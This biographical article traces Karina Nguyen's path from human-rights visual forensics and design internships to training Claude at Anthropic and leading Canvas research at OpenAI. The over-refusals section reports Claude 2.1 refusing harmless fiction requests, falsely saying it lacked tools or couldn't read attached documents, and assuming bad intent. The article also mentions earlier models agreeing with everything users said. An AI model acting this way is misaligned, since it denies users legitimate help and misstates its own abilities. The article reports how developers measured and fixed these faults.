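# The career of Karina Nguyen, from design and visual journalism to AI research

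## What did Karina Nguyen do before she worked on AI models?

Karina Nguyen is a designer and AI researcher who has worked on the AI assistants Claude, made by Anthropic, and ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. As a student at the University of California, Berkeley, she worked on human-rights investigations, product design and newsroom software. Anthropic hired her in 2022 as a front-end engineer and product designer, and she moved into research there. In May 2024 she announced her move to OpenAI, where she led the research for Canvas, a workspace in ChatGPT for writing and coding. By 2026 she had founded a company called Thoughtful, according to *Karina Nguyen*, a biography by the conference organizer AI Engineer.

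Most of her later work concerns training language models, which happens in stages. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions; given one question, it may produce five more. Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves in chosen ways. Developers train it on example conversations with good answers, then usually score answers it generates itself and adjust it toward the ones that scored well. Either people or a model can write the examples, and developers call the model-written ones synthetic data.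 An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores a model on a task or behavior, such as the share of science questions it gets right or the share of harmless requests it refuses. Developers run evals throughout post-training because a change that fixes one behavior can damage another.

### Studies at Berkeley

Nguyen started at Berkeley as an architecture major. She wrote on an early version of her personal website that by her fourth year she was studying data science with an emphasis on cognition, along with public policy and sustainable design. She was also taking part in Brian Barsky's computer vision research and in a cartography lab. DOC's *Karina Nguyen*, an author biography from her student years, lists the same subjects and change of major. AI Engineer lists "geospatial systems", which would fit her cartography work, instead of sustainable design.

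It is less clear whether she took a degree, and when. *Karina Nguyen*, an aggregated profile on me.sh, lists an undated bachelor's degree in computer science, but she described her subject differently. In early 2025 she told the podcast Latent Space that she had been looking for a full-time job in the spring when the war in Ukraine began, which would fit a student finishing in 2022 but does not confirm it.

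### Visual forensics at the Human Rights Center

At Berkeley's Human Rights Center, Nguyen did what DOC calls visual forensics for journalists and litigation, in cases of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The center investigates violations of human rights and humanitarian law, builds legal cases, and trains students to investigate, according to Article 3's *Human Rights Center*.

In visual forensics, investigators test pictures as evidence. A video on social media usually comes with a caption giving a place and a date, but anybody could have typed it. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at The New York Times, told WAN-IFRA, a news publishers' association, that the journalistic version combines ordinary reporting with digital forensics. Reporters sift through large volumes of video, photographs and audio, study satellite images, and sometimes reconstruct a crime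 scene in three dimensions. Much of the work is geolocation and chronolocation. Geolocation means finding where a camera stood by matching landmarks and the horizon to reference images, as Myanmar Witness' *Reports Visual* explains. Chronolocation means working out when the camera was recording.

After the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, for example, the center's Investigations Lab worked with Associated Press reporters on footage of soldiers shooting civilians. One video showed a motorcycle carrying three men down a city street. A soldier in the back of a pickup truck opened fire, one man fell, and the other two ran.

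The lab's researchers first collected some 2,000 to 3,000 tweets by scraping social media and searched them for recurring patterns, the center's director, Alexa Koenig, said in PBS NewsHour's *Myanmar military killing protestors, civilians as 'psychological warfare' after coup*. To verify the motorcycle video, the team then used reverse image searches, satellite images and a sun-shadow calculator, according to the Associated Press' *Myanmar junta using bodies to terrorize civilians*.

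Investigators use a reverse image search to check whether a video is older than claimed. They take a still from the video and look for other copies online. If a copy dates from before the supposed date, the video shows some other event. Finding no older copy proves much less, since the footage might never have been posted before. Investigators use satellite images to check where the video was filmed. They note fixed things in the frame, such as a bend in the road, a wall or the shape of a roof, and look for a spot where the same things appear in the same arrangement from above.

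An investigator who knows the place and date can work out the time from the shadows. An upright object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan α, where α is the sun's angle above the horizon. A two-meter post casts a two-meter shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 1.15 meters when it is at 60 degrees. The sun reaches the same height twice a day, once before noon and once after, so the shadow's length gives two possible times, and the investigator uses the shadow's direction to choose between them. A sun-shadow calculator can do this calculation for any location and date.

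The team placed the shooting outside a high school on Azarni Road in Dawei, a town in southern Myanmar, at 10:38 a.m. The military hospital that released the 17-year-old victim's body gave the cause of death as a fall from a motorcycle, but the video shows gunfire and a man dropping to the ground. It doesn't show who ordered the shooting, or whether anyone did. Koenig told PBS NewsHour that she believed the Associated Press had also gone back to its own sources for more detail. The investigation found more than 130 other instances, the basis for its wider claim that the junta was using the dead and wounded to frighten the population.

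Courts have begun to accept material like this. Koenig pointed to arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court that drew on videos from Facebook. The Human Rights Center and the UN's human rights office wrote a set of standards for such work, the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations.

Investigators also use satellite images to assess damage in places nobody can reach. *Assessing Wartime Destruction in Ukraine* (Makaryan, 2024) describes a map that The New York Times made with researchers at the City University of New York and Oregon State University. They analyzed more than 10,000 images, taken over several years, for small changes in blocks and single buildings, and counted over 900 destroyed schools, hospitals and churches. Nguyen has no known connection to that project, but its scale shows why an investigator would want computer vision, the branch of AI that deals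 with images. A program can compare pictures of the same street from two dates and flag the buildings that look different, or search hours of video for a type of vehicle. A person then checks a few hundred candidates instead of many thousands of images.

Biographies written at the time and later confirm that Nguyen did this kind of work, but no known byline or credit ties her to a particular investigation. She told Latent Space that the reporting was for teams "like the New York Times" and the Associated Press, all of it through the Human Rights Center. The published accounts of the Dawei case do not mention her. me.sh credits her with contributions to Pulitzer Prize-winning reporting but names no story. PrometheusRoot's *Karina Nguyen*, an unsigned profile, says she investigated war crimes with Bellingcat, a group that specializes in online evidence, and with Amnesty International. This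 is possible, since GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reported that Bellingcat's founder and the manager of Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps had both taught student investigators at a training summit, but that is thin support for a claim about one student.

### Design and newsroom software

Her early website also lists companies, including The New York Times; Dropbox, which stores files; Square, which handles payments; Primer.ai, whose software analyzes large collections of text; and Fireflies.ai, which transcribes meetings. AI Engineer describes her time at all five as internships. The AI Conference's *About*, a biography from her Anthropic years, calls her a "design engineer" who worked on prototypes, journalism tools and product features. The podcast introduction transcribed by Metacast describes her as an engineer at the newspaper and a designer at Dropbox and Square.

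Some later profiles, including the Latent Space hosts' written introduction and PrometheusRoot, add Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Her website, AI Engineer and The AI Conference do not list it, so it is probably a mistake. The confusion may have arisen because her design portfolio is a Notion page.

That portfolio is almost certainly hers. Its heading is a web domain in her name, and it lists the same clients as her personal website, including small ones such as Lovers Magazine, the language-learning company Hallo and Berkeley's Blum Center.

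The portfolio's *Dropbox* case study describes Nguyen's summer as a product design intern on a team responsible for shared workspaces. People collaborating on files in Dropbox were getting unwanted notifications, and the settings for turning them off were spread across the website, the desktop program and the phone app. The case study identifies two technical faults. Some notifications reached people through the wrong channel or at the wrong time, and others went out on every channel at once. Nguyen compared how competing products handled the problem and made a matrix of the trade-offs between different notification models. She also reviewed earlier studies by Dropbox's design researchers, talked to some of them, and mapped the points in a user's work where a notification would be relevant. She hypothesized that clear controls would lead people to collaborate more on the work that mattered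 to them and to keep using the product.

*Mesh*, an earlier and more experimental project, ran from August to October 2019. It was a redesign of the terminal, the window in which programmers type text commands. According to the case study, the terminal dates from the mid-1960s and has hardly changed in almost 50 years, although the way people work has. A programming team's most useful scripts tend to get lost in internal documentation, old Slack messages, or one person's command history. Mesh brought those scripts into the command line, where the team would use them. Nguyen was the designer, and the portfolio lists the project as the winner of the Pioneer Challenge, a contest.

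Nguyen did product engineering at The New York Times. She told Latent Space that she worked mostly on research prototypes and on storytelling features for the mobile app. She also said the team was considering how to use natural language processing, software that analyzes text, on the paper's archives. Her portfolio lists one of her Times projects as launched and another as confidential.

### From investigations to AI

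In the Latent Space interview, Nguyen traced her path to AI mostly to computer vision for investigative journalism, not to those design jobs. She worked on it with the Human Rights Center and also worked with professors at Berkeley's AI research lab. There she learned about vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Understanding one therefore makes it much easier to understand the other. On her early website she also mentioned emotion recognition with deep learning and art made with GANs, pairs of neural networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

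Nguyen said her early prototypes mostly used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one part for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two parts together on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between an image embedding u and a text embedding v, u·v / (|u||v|), then measures how well the text suits the picture, without anyone having to label the pictures by hand first.

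Nguyen built Inter Alia, her search engine for clothes, on this idea. According to AI Engineer, it combined image-text embeddings with ordinary-language queries, so people could search by mood or occasion instead of fixed keywords. A search of this kind computes the embedding of every product photograph in advance, then embeds the query and returns the photographs with the highest cosines. In an October 2023 post, Nguyen dated the launch to about a year earlier, which puts it around the time she started at Anthropic. She wrote that the project brought her "some exciting co-founding opportunities". The post's opening lines appear in Reletter's *sémaphore*, a directory entry for her newsletter.

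The hosts of Latent Space also credited her with early interface designs for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and in their notes they describe these designs as an inspiration for Canvas. When they asked her about the designs, she talked about CLIP, so the hosts are the main source for the claim that she designed interfaces for GPT-3.

Nguyen found Anthropic through the work of Chris Olah, who had studied interpretability at Google and later co-founded the company. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts inside a neural network compute. Much of Olah's research at Google dealt with networks that recognize images, the kind of system Nguyen was already using.

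Nguyen, who grew up in eastern Ukraine, was looking for a full-time job in early 2022 when Russia began its full-scale invasion. She told Latent Space that the search "got distracted". She thought her best option at the time was to stay at The New York Times and turn her internship into a permanent job. She also wrote about the war, publishing a post on hybrid warfare titled "cyberwarcrime and punishment" in *sémaphore* that July.

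Nguyen wanted to work in AI and applied to Anthropic through its website. The company turned her down because it was not hiring for the work she wanted, which was product or front-end engineering (building the part of a program that users see). When a front-end engineering job later opened, she applied again.

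## How did she move from building Claude's interface to training Claude?

Anthropic hired Nguyen the second time she applied, and she confirmed to Latent Space that she was the company's first designer. She thought she had started in August 2022, when Anthropic had 60 or 70 employees. On October 13, she published a post in *sémaphore* titled "I am joining Anthropic, AI safety research lab". Both dates may be right, since people often announce a job weeks after starting it.

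Anthropic was only beginning to build products at the time. As Nguyen understood it, the company saw selling them as the best way to pay for its safety research.

### Claude in Slack

The first product was Claude in Slack, which put the assistant inside the office messaging program. Someone who had missed a long discussion could tag Claude in the thread and ask for a summary. In *OpenAI researcher on why soft skills are the future of work* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Nguyen described an early prototype in which Claude summarized a channel every Monday, or several channels every Friday as a sort of company news bulletin. She also remembered that people learned a lot about prompting from using Claude in a shared space.

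Outside developers can use only the buttons, menus and message formats that Slack allows. Nguyen told Latent Space that the team thought of features that would not fit within those limits, and did not want to depend on another company's platform. She could imagine Claude reading uploaded files or documents in Google Drive, but the team never built that. She recalled that Anthropic shut the Slack product down in about 2023, after ChatGPT had turned attention to other uses.

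### The two-week chat interface

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Soon afterward, Nguyen's manager challenged her to build a similar interface in two weeks. She agreed, but later called that a beginner's mistake because she should have asked for twice as long. By her estimate, she wrote the first 50,000 lines of code without the usual review by a second programmer, because nobody on the deployment team of six or seven people was free to do it. This code was the start of Claude.ai, the website where people talk to Claude.

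Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, with a web chat interface and an API, which lets other companies' programs use the model, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Claude* (2023). Claude.ai did not open to the public until July 11, when it launched in beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023). When the Latent Space hosts asked why OpenAI had reached the public first, Nguyen said that Claude 1.3, the model before Claude 2, hallucinated a lot. She remembered it as extremely creative, but didn't think Anthropic's leaders were convinced that it was the right model to release.

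### File upload and a shared document

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. When Anthropic extended Claude's to 100,000 tokens, roughly 75,000 English words, people could give it an entire book, but they needed a convenient way to do so. Nguyen's solution was a file upload button. In a later Stanford lecture, *RL as a Co-Design of Product and Research*, she used the button as an example of putting an unfamiliar capability into a familiar form. She had also considered using the larger context window for a chat that never ran out of room, but people already knew how to attach a document and ask about it.

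An upload feature of this kind needs no new training. The program extracts the file's text and places it in the model's prompt with the user's question. Nguyen could therefore try the idea by prompting the model herself before anyone built the feature. She told Lenny's Podcast that people loved the demo and that it made her see prompting as a way for designers and product managers to prototype. Financial firms were especially interested because their staff often had to find specific answers across several long reports.

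She used the same method for smaller features. To title a new conversation, Claude received the user's five latest conversations and a question about their style, then wrote a title to match. She also wanted to offer each user opening prompts based on their interests.

In 2023 she sketched a more ambitious idea, a "Claude workspace" in which a person and Claude would write in the same document. She took the idea from Tom Riddle's diary in the Harry Potter books, which writes back to whoever writes in it. Anthropic later introduced Artifacts, a feature that shows documents and code beside the chat, and the Latent Space hosts asked whether it had come from her workspace. Nguyen did not claim that it had. She said the product team had grown after she left it and had its own ideas, and that perhaps its members had looked at her explorations. Her own version was only for writing. She returned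 to the idea of a shared document at OpenAI, with Canvas.

### Why she moved to research

Nguyen told Lenny's Podcast that one reason for the move was that she could see Claude getting better at front-end engineering, which she loved. If Claude could soon build new features for the app she was working on, training Claude looked like the more lasting job. She added, in early 2025, that models were not yet as good as the best front-end engineers she worked with.

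At Stanford, Nguyen gave a reason that had more to do with design, saying she had realized at Anthropic that creating a new kind of interface requires training the model for it. For example, a designer can draw the page and cursor for a shared document, but users will be irritated if the model rewrites the whole text when they ask it to make one paragraph friendlier. A prompt can correct some of this behavior, and post-training can correct more. The two reasons are compatible, though she gave both about two years after the move.

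She has not given a date for the move. She was still on the product engineering team when she worked on the shared document in 2023. If she led the training of Claude Instant 1.2, which came out that August, she must have switched by the summer.

Nguyen (2023) considered both kinds of work in an essay from this period, *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?*, placing herself between cautious researchers and builders racing to invent new forms of interaction. She argued that treating safety and capability as opposites was counterproductive, and gave hallucination as an example that was hard to assign to either side. She did not mention changing jobs. The essay is dated May 17, 2023, but her newsletter's archive lists it under May 2024. The earlier date is more likely because she mentions a recent Senate hearing, and senators had questioned OpenAI's chief executive,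 Sam Altman, about AI on May 16, 2023.

### Claude Instant 1.2

Claude Instant was Anthropic's faster, cheaper model. Version 1.2 came out on August 9, 2023, according to The Decoder's *Claude Instant 1.2 shows notable gains in math, coding, reasoning, and safety* (2023). The AI Conference, in its biography of Nguyen from around that time, credits her with leading the model's training and adding the model to the API. It describes her research as work on honesty and reducing hallucinations.

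Anthropic's *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* reports that the model got 86.7% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, up from 80.9% for version 1.1, which is about 30% fewer wrong answers. Its score on a test of writing short programs rose from 52.8% to 58.7%. Anthropic also reported fewer hallucinations and more resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These were the company's own tests. The claim that Nguyen led the training comes only from that speaker biography, and such biographies usually draw on what the speaker supplies. But the claim is specific and was made at the time, which makes it more credible than a general description written years later.

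She also co-authored research papers at Anthropic, including work on breaking hard questions into simpler ones.

### Claude 3

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, as a family of three models. In ascending order of capability, they were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Opus and Sonnet were available immediately, and Haiku followed later.

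Accounts differ on how large a part Nguyen played in training the Claude 3 models. Lenny Rachitsky, the host of Lenny's Podcast, introduced her as having "led work on post-training and evaluation" for them. Nguyen more modestly told Latent Space that she was part of a post-training team of 10 or 12 people, worked mostly on Haiku, developed new evals, and wrote the entire model card, the document in which Anthropic reported the models' training, test results and limits. AI Engineer names her as research lead for Canvas but lists the post-training of Claude only among her contributions. She may have led some part of the work, such as the evals, but her own description is the better guide. Anthropic published the card under the company's name, so the claim that she wrote it also relies on her own account.

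Haiku, a small model, did as well as or better than Claude 2 on most text-only tasks, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*. Nguyen told Lenny's Podcast that Claude 2 was far bigger, and she attributed the gains of small models to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The team spent much of its time on side effects. Nguyen told Latent Space that a project like this produces perhaps 70 models along the way, each with its own "brain damage", meaning bugs. In her favorite example, some of the training data taught Claude that it has no physical body, so that it wouldn't pretend to be a person. Other data taught it to call software tools, including one that sets an alarm. Each set of examples was reasonable, but they conflicted when a user asked for an alarm, and the model sometimes apologized and refused even though it had the tool.

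Such a fault is hard to predict by reading either data set alone. The team had to train a model, test it, find the fault and change the data, which Nguyen compared to debugging software. The hosts asked how this careful method fitted with "YOLO runs", in which researchers put many untested changes into one large training run and hope for the best. She said a lab with plenty of computing power can try two or three such runs, while a lab with less has to choose its experiments ruthlessly.

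### The model card and a noisy test

When Nguyen compiled the results for the card, the test she found most interesting was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that people can't easily answer by searching the web. She believed Anthropic was the first lab to publish scores on it. The score changed a lot between runs because a model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can reason to the right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the next. She remembered that the team ran the test about five times and reported the average.

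Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in a model's score. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. The standard deviation of its score from run to run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by five points, enough to be mistaken for progress. Averaging five independent runs divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 1.6 points. But no number of repeats can show whether a different 200 questions might suit the model better or worse.

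Comparing Claude with its competitors was harder still. Nguyen said that none of the numbers in such a table are "apples to apples". She had to read the appendix of OpenAI's GPT-4 report to find out how the company had run each test, then try to match its settings. Even a small difference in format can change a score. If a grading program looks for the answer on the first line and the model begins with a blank line, a correct answer is marked wrong. She recalled that Claude kept doing badly on HELM, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford, and blamed the way the researchers had prompted it. She was a developer explaining her own model's poor scores, but the problem is real. A lab can use one format for every model, which may put some at a disadvantage, or adapt the format to each and lose the common standard.

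### Behavioral design

Nguyen also added a section on "behavioral design" to the card. She told Latent Space that nobody was really using the term for models at the time, and that a senior colleague named Jared liked the section and agreed to keep it. She described behavioral design as product design extended to the model itself. Just as a product designer decides what happens when a user presses a button, a behavioral designer decides how the model should act in a given setting, such as whether to ask a question before starting or what tone to take. The developers then train the model to act that way.

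Anthropic had paid little attention to Claude's personality before this. Users told the company that Claude 2 wrote better than other models and had a certain character, which Nguyen said was entirely unintentional. The team worked deliberately on Claude's personality for Claude 3. Nguyen worked with Amanda Askell, who did much of the work on Claude's character, and there was no dedicated team until around the release or later. At Stanford, Nguyen listed some behaviors a team might want. A model should give opinions but label them as opinions, and it should not agree with everything a user says, as many models did in 2022 and 2023. It should also be able to explain what its own product can do, because users ask.

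General values such as honesty and harmlessness are too vague to train on directly, so developers have to break them down into situations and write examples of a good response in each. The values also conflict. A model that helps with everything will sometimes help with something dangerous, but too much training for harmlessness will make a model refuse legitimate requests, such as a novelist's. Nguyen called balancing them more an art than a science.

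### How the team tackled over-refusals

Claude 2.1 had this problem badly. It refused requests that sounded harmful but were not, such as a request for a dialogue between two characters planning a heist. At Stanford, Nguyen described the fix in detail. She warned that part of her account, on preparing training data, was a general approach and "not particularly what has happened" with Claude.

The team began by comparing versions. Claude 2.0 had refused fewer harmless prompts than the newer model, so something that changed between the two must have increased refusals, and the team used the older model as a baseline. They also wrote down how Claude should behave. It should interpret requests charitably. When it refused, it should speak in the first person and take responsibility, without judging the user. It could acknowledge that the refusal might be annoying and ask whether the user would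 change the request. Nguyen took these rules from nonviolent communication, a method for handling conflict between people.

Next they sorted the refusals into groups. Claude had refused some plainly harmless prompts and some requests involving fiction. It had also said it couldn't see a user's notes when it had a tool for viewing them, and that it couldn't read long documents people had attached. Sometimes it assumed bad intent. The sorting mattered because the groups could have different causes. The tool refusals might come from the data about having no body, while the fiction refusals had more to do with the balance between examples of helpfulness and examples of harmlessness. A single batch of examples of saying yes would not have fixed both, and might have made Claude more willing to help with harmful requests.

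To measure progress, they built evals from user prompts that had triggered refusals. They also had a model generate prompts on the borderline between harmful and harmless, including what Nguyen called "edgy creative writing". In addition, they used public collections, including XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

The general method she then described uses preference data, pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that answer B is better than answer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))), and training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. The assistant then learns from these scores through reinforcement learning.

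Nguyen recommended pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. For the heist dialogue, one answer might refuse with a lecture and the other politely, or one might refuse and the other write the scene, with tone and length kept as similar as possible. The simplest way to make pairs is to take one answer from each of two models and always prefer the better model's, but those answers will differ in many ways at once. If the better model also writes longer answers, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding length, and the assistant will learn to ramble. People can write single-feature pairs, but that is expensive. A model can also generate them from a constitution, a written list of principles for its behavior.

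Finally, the developers retrain the model with the new data and run the evals again, including those for unrelated abilities. Nguyen told a student that one eval score might rise while another fell, and that the work became harder to control as developers taught a model more tools and skills. A full retraining gives the cleanest comparison with the old model, but training the existing model a little further takes less compute.

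Nguyen showed the students a plot comparing refusals by Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, along with sample answers. When asked to draft a science fiction novel about a surveillance system, Claude 3 complied. The samples illustrate the improvement but can't show which change produced it, because Claude 3 was a new model family that differed from Claude 2.1 in much more than its refusal data.

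## What did she do at OpenAI, and what came next?

Nguyen announced her move from Anthropic to OpenAI on May 16, 2024, in a newsletter post titled "Things I learned at Anthropic". She estimated that Anthropic had grown to about 700 people by the time she left.

Nguyen told Latent Space that she joined OpenAI to work with a colleague called John, and that she was sad when he left. She almost certainly meant John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. According to Fortune (2025), he left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which she had just left herself. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), which announced her main project, lists him among its supporting leaders. The interview transcript also mentions a "John" who ran OpenAI's model design team, but Nguyen called that person "she". The transcript contains many misheard names, and this one is probably Joanne Jang, who is also in the canvas credits.

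Nguyen also found OpenAI more willing to take product risks and said she had more creative freedom there, while Anthropic focused more on business customers. She made this comparison after several months at OpenAI, so these differences may not have been why she moved.

She started as a researcher, with Barret Zoph as her manager. She called herself "a tech lead, basically" on Canvas, and OpenAI's credits list her as research lead. By early 2025 she was a research manager and post-training lead in Model Behavior, according to the hosts of Latent Space. Her team designed new ways of using models and did the training those designs required. The date of her promotion isn't public, but in January 2025 she published notes on management in her newsletter.

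### The pitch for Canvas

Canvas is a second pane in ChatGPT where the user and the model can both edit a document or program while the conversation continues beside it. In an ordinary chat, every revision arrives as a new message, so anyone working on a long text has to scroll back to see what changed. Nguyen had sketched a similar workspace for Claude in 2023.

She pitched the idea to Zoph around July 4, 2024, during a company break. She remembered this as roughly her first month at OpenAI, which suggests that she started work some weeks after announcing the move. She didn't yet know how to get the product staff to work on a researcher's idea, and she credited Zoph and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, with finding people for it. The planned team was Nguyen as the researcher and five or six engineers. She already knew only one of the engineers, Thomas Dimson, who built the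 first prototype.

OpenAI released Canvas as a beta on October 3, 2024. By then the credits listed three other core researchers and twelve people in engineering, product and design. Zoph had left the company in September, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). Nguyen later said development took about four months, though the launch came only three months after the pitch.

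Nguyen thought Canvas was one of the first OpenAI projects in which research and product staff worked together from the beginning. At Stanford, she contrasted this with her internships at Dropbox and Square, where a written specification went first to designers and then to software engineers. On Canvas, the research and product staff could hand problems to each other. If a behavior was hard to train into the model, for example, the engineers might handle it in the program instead.

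### Prompting first, then training

The team started with the existing GPT-4o, without training it further. They described Canvas to the model as a tool and wrote instructions for using it. A prompted version like this is quick to build and gives the team a baseline to improve on. It handled some requests, but the team kept finding cases that better instructions did not fix.

They then wrote evals for the behavior they wanted. Nguyen told Latent Space that a team should check whether the prompted model fails these evals, because a test it already passes can't show improvement. OpenAI used more than 20 automated evals for Canvas.

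Writing the evals was difficult because nobody had used the product yet. The team had to guess what people would ask for, including requests that combined Canvas with web search or image generation. They did not test every combination.

Next they retrained GPT-4o with the Canvas data added. Nguyen said they retrained the "entire" model, but she must have meant its post-training. She told the Stanford students that she worked mostly on post-training and that nobody can run pre-training on their own.

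All the data for this stage was synthetic, and some of it came from o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its method, but in this kind of distillation, a stronger model usually writes varied user requests and documents. It then works out a good response to each, including whether to open the canvas and what to change. Researchers inspect samples, discard bad ones, and train the other model on the rest. GPT-4o could learn from such examples to respond directly, without the long reasoning.

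Nguyen said at Stanford that such a data set can be small enough for researchers to inspect by hand, and that variety matters more than volume. Training on the stronger model's output can do harm if its examples are too similar. The claim that Canvas needed no human-written data applies only to this stage. GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people still judged some of the results.

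### When to open the canvas

OpenAI trained the model to open the canvas for a request such as "Write a blog post about the history of coffee beans", but to answer in the chat when someone wanted help cooking a new recipe for dinner. Both requests could produce a page of text, but the user will probably revise the blog post.

The model can open the canvas when the user doesn't want it or fail to open it when the user does, and reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose the first mistake does harm a, the second does harm b, and the user wants the canvas with probability p. The model should then open it when p is greater than a / (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally annoying, that threshold is one half. If interrupting a programmer is three times as bad as leaving the code in the chat, it is three quarters. GPT-4o learned from examples, not an explicit formula, but OpenAI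 made the same kind of trade-off. The company favored opening the canvas for writing and deliberately held the model back for code, to avoid disrupting heavy users.

OpenAI reported 83% accuracy for writing and 94% for code, both better than the prompted version. The writing figure seems to count only the requests for which the canvas should have opened, so it gives little idea of how often the canvas opened when it shouldn't have. A model that opened it every time would score 100%, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had improved this number at the expense of correctly staying in the chat.

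Nguyen said one of the trickiest decisions was whether to use Canvas or ChatGPT's data analysis tool, which writes and runs Python code. Two people can upload a spreadsheet and ask for a sales chart in the same words, when one wants only the chart and the other wants a program to edit and use again next month.

### Edit or rewrite

Once the canvas is open, the model has to decide how much of the document to change. Suppose a user has a one-page announcement for a school fair in June and types "Move the fair to September." The simplest edit replaces the date in the heading and leaves the user's sentences alone. But the new date would then conflict with the text further down, which describes the fair as a celebration of the last week of school and asks volunteers to sign up by May 15.

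The model could edit all three places, but only if it detects that the second and third depend on the date. Rewriting the whole page is more likely to produce a consistent announcement, but it may also spoil a joke that the user liked or lose a phone number. Neither method can supply the new deadline for volunteers, which the user never mentioned.

OpenAI trained the model to make a targeted edit when the user had selected some text, and otherwise to favor a rewrite. The selection marks where to work, which removes much of the guessing. In the example, though, a user who selected only the heading would still end up with the wrong deadline.

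For code, the team found that the model was surprisingly bad at producing diffs, which list the exact lines to remove and insert. A small error in a diff can put the right code in the wrong place. Rewriting the whole file was more accurate, but changing one line of a 400-line program then meant generating all 400 lines again. Nguyen described this as a choice between improving a basic skill of the model and working around its weakness.

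OpenAI reported that the trained model did 18% better at targeted edits than the prompted GPT-4o. It is unclear from the wording whether this means 18 percentage points or a relative gain of 18%. From a baseline of 50%, the first would give 68% and the second 59%.

### Comments and writing quality

The model also learned to comment on a passage without changing it. Automated tests can check whether the model opened the canvas, but they can't easily measure whether a comment is useful or obvious, so OpenAI had people grade the comments. The trained model did 30% better than the prompted version on accuracy and 16% better on quality.

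OpenAI ran these tests itself and warned that the prompted version's results depended heavily on its prompt. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Still, the comparison was the relevant one for the team, which had to decide whether training was worth the effort.

At the same time, Nguyen was working on ChatGPT's writing in general. She and the writers on the model design team drew up rubrics for common kinds of text, such as emails and cover letters, and people scored the model's drafts against them. She considered teaching a model to write creatively a separate and much longer research problem.

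OpenAI first offered Canvas as a separate option in the model menu because the team wanted user feedback quickly and adding it to the main model would have taken longer. Nguyen said the improvements later went into the regular GPT-4o. She thought the original beta had been more creative than the version she was using in early 2025. She attributed this to the complexity of the data, since two versions of a model can differ noticeably even when developers put the same material into both.

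### Tasks

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Tasks, which lets ChatGPT carry out an instruction at a set time. Nguyen called it "purely" the project of her resident, Vivek, a junior researcher she supervised, though introductions often list it among her products. She said he and the product team built it in under two months, using her method from Canvas, and that the project taught her about management.

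Some users had already been asking ChatGPT for reminders, even though it couldn't send them. A reminder is a simple feature, but a scheduled instruction can also use ChatGPT's other tools. In the conference talk *Creating Agents That Co-Create*, Nguyen (2025) gave the examples of a story that continues every day and a regular search for news on a user's interests. She said she had not fully appreciated this until Tasks was released. She also traced the idea to the weekly summaries in her Claude in Slack prototype.

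Nguyen told Latent Space that in the first version, the model did not work well when someone set up several tasks, and that users had to specify what they wanted and when. She hoped the model would eventually recognize a person's habits and suggest tasks itself.

### Showing o1's reasoning

Another of her early projects at OpenAI involved o1, the company's first model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. This helps with hard problems, but it leaves the user waiting, sometimes for minutes, with nothing happening on the screen.

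Nguyen and her colleagues decided to show the model's reasoning while it was still working. In the conference talk, she said that users saw a stream of summaries of the model's thoughts. At Stanford she added that each thought was shown only briefly and that the team trained the model to present them this way. A summary makes the wait easier and may show that the model has misunderstood the question, but it is a poor way to check the answer because it can omit the step that went wrong.

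Lenny's Podcast lists "the o1 language model" among the products she was pivotal in developing, and its spoken introduction, transcribed by Metacast, says she helped build it. Her own accounts support a narrower claim, that she worked on how o1's reasoning was presented to users, including some of the training this required. AI Engineer says only that she "contributed to reasoning models". She also told Latent Space that she didn't fully know how best to use o1 and mostly explored synthetic data with it, which makes it unlikely that she led the work on its reasoning.

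She also contributed to SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy.

### Canvas and Tasks in 2026

Canvas was still part of ChatGPT in June 2026. By then, according to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, it could run Python programs, display web pages, highlight changes between versions and export documents to Word. It generally opened for anything longer than ten lines, but it did not work with OpenAI's "pro" models.

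It is unclear whether a newer OpenAI product will replace Canvas. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI launched Spaces, an environment where people and AI agents work together (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*). In November, Barlow (2026) reviewed what appears to be the same product for Plus subscribers in *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs*. It holds pages, slides, images and uploaded files, and it replaced the Library in ChatGPT's sidebar. One of the Latent Space hosts had described Canvas as Google Docs turned around, with the chat in front and the document at the side. Space moves OpenAI closer to the Google Docs layout.

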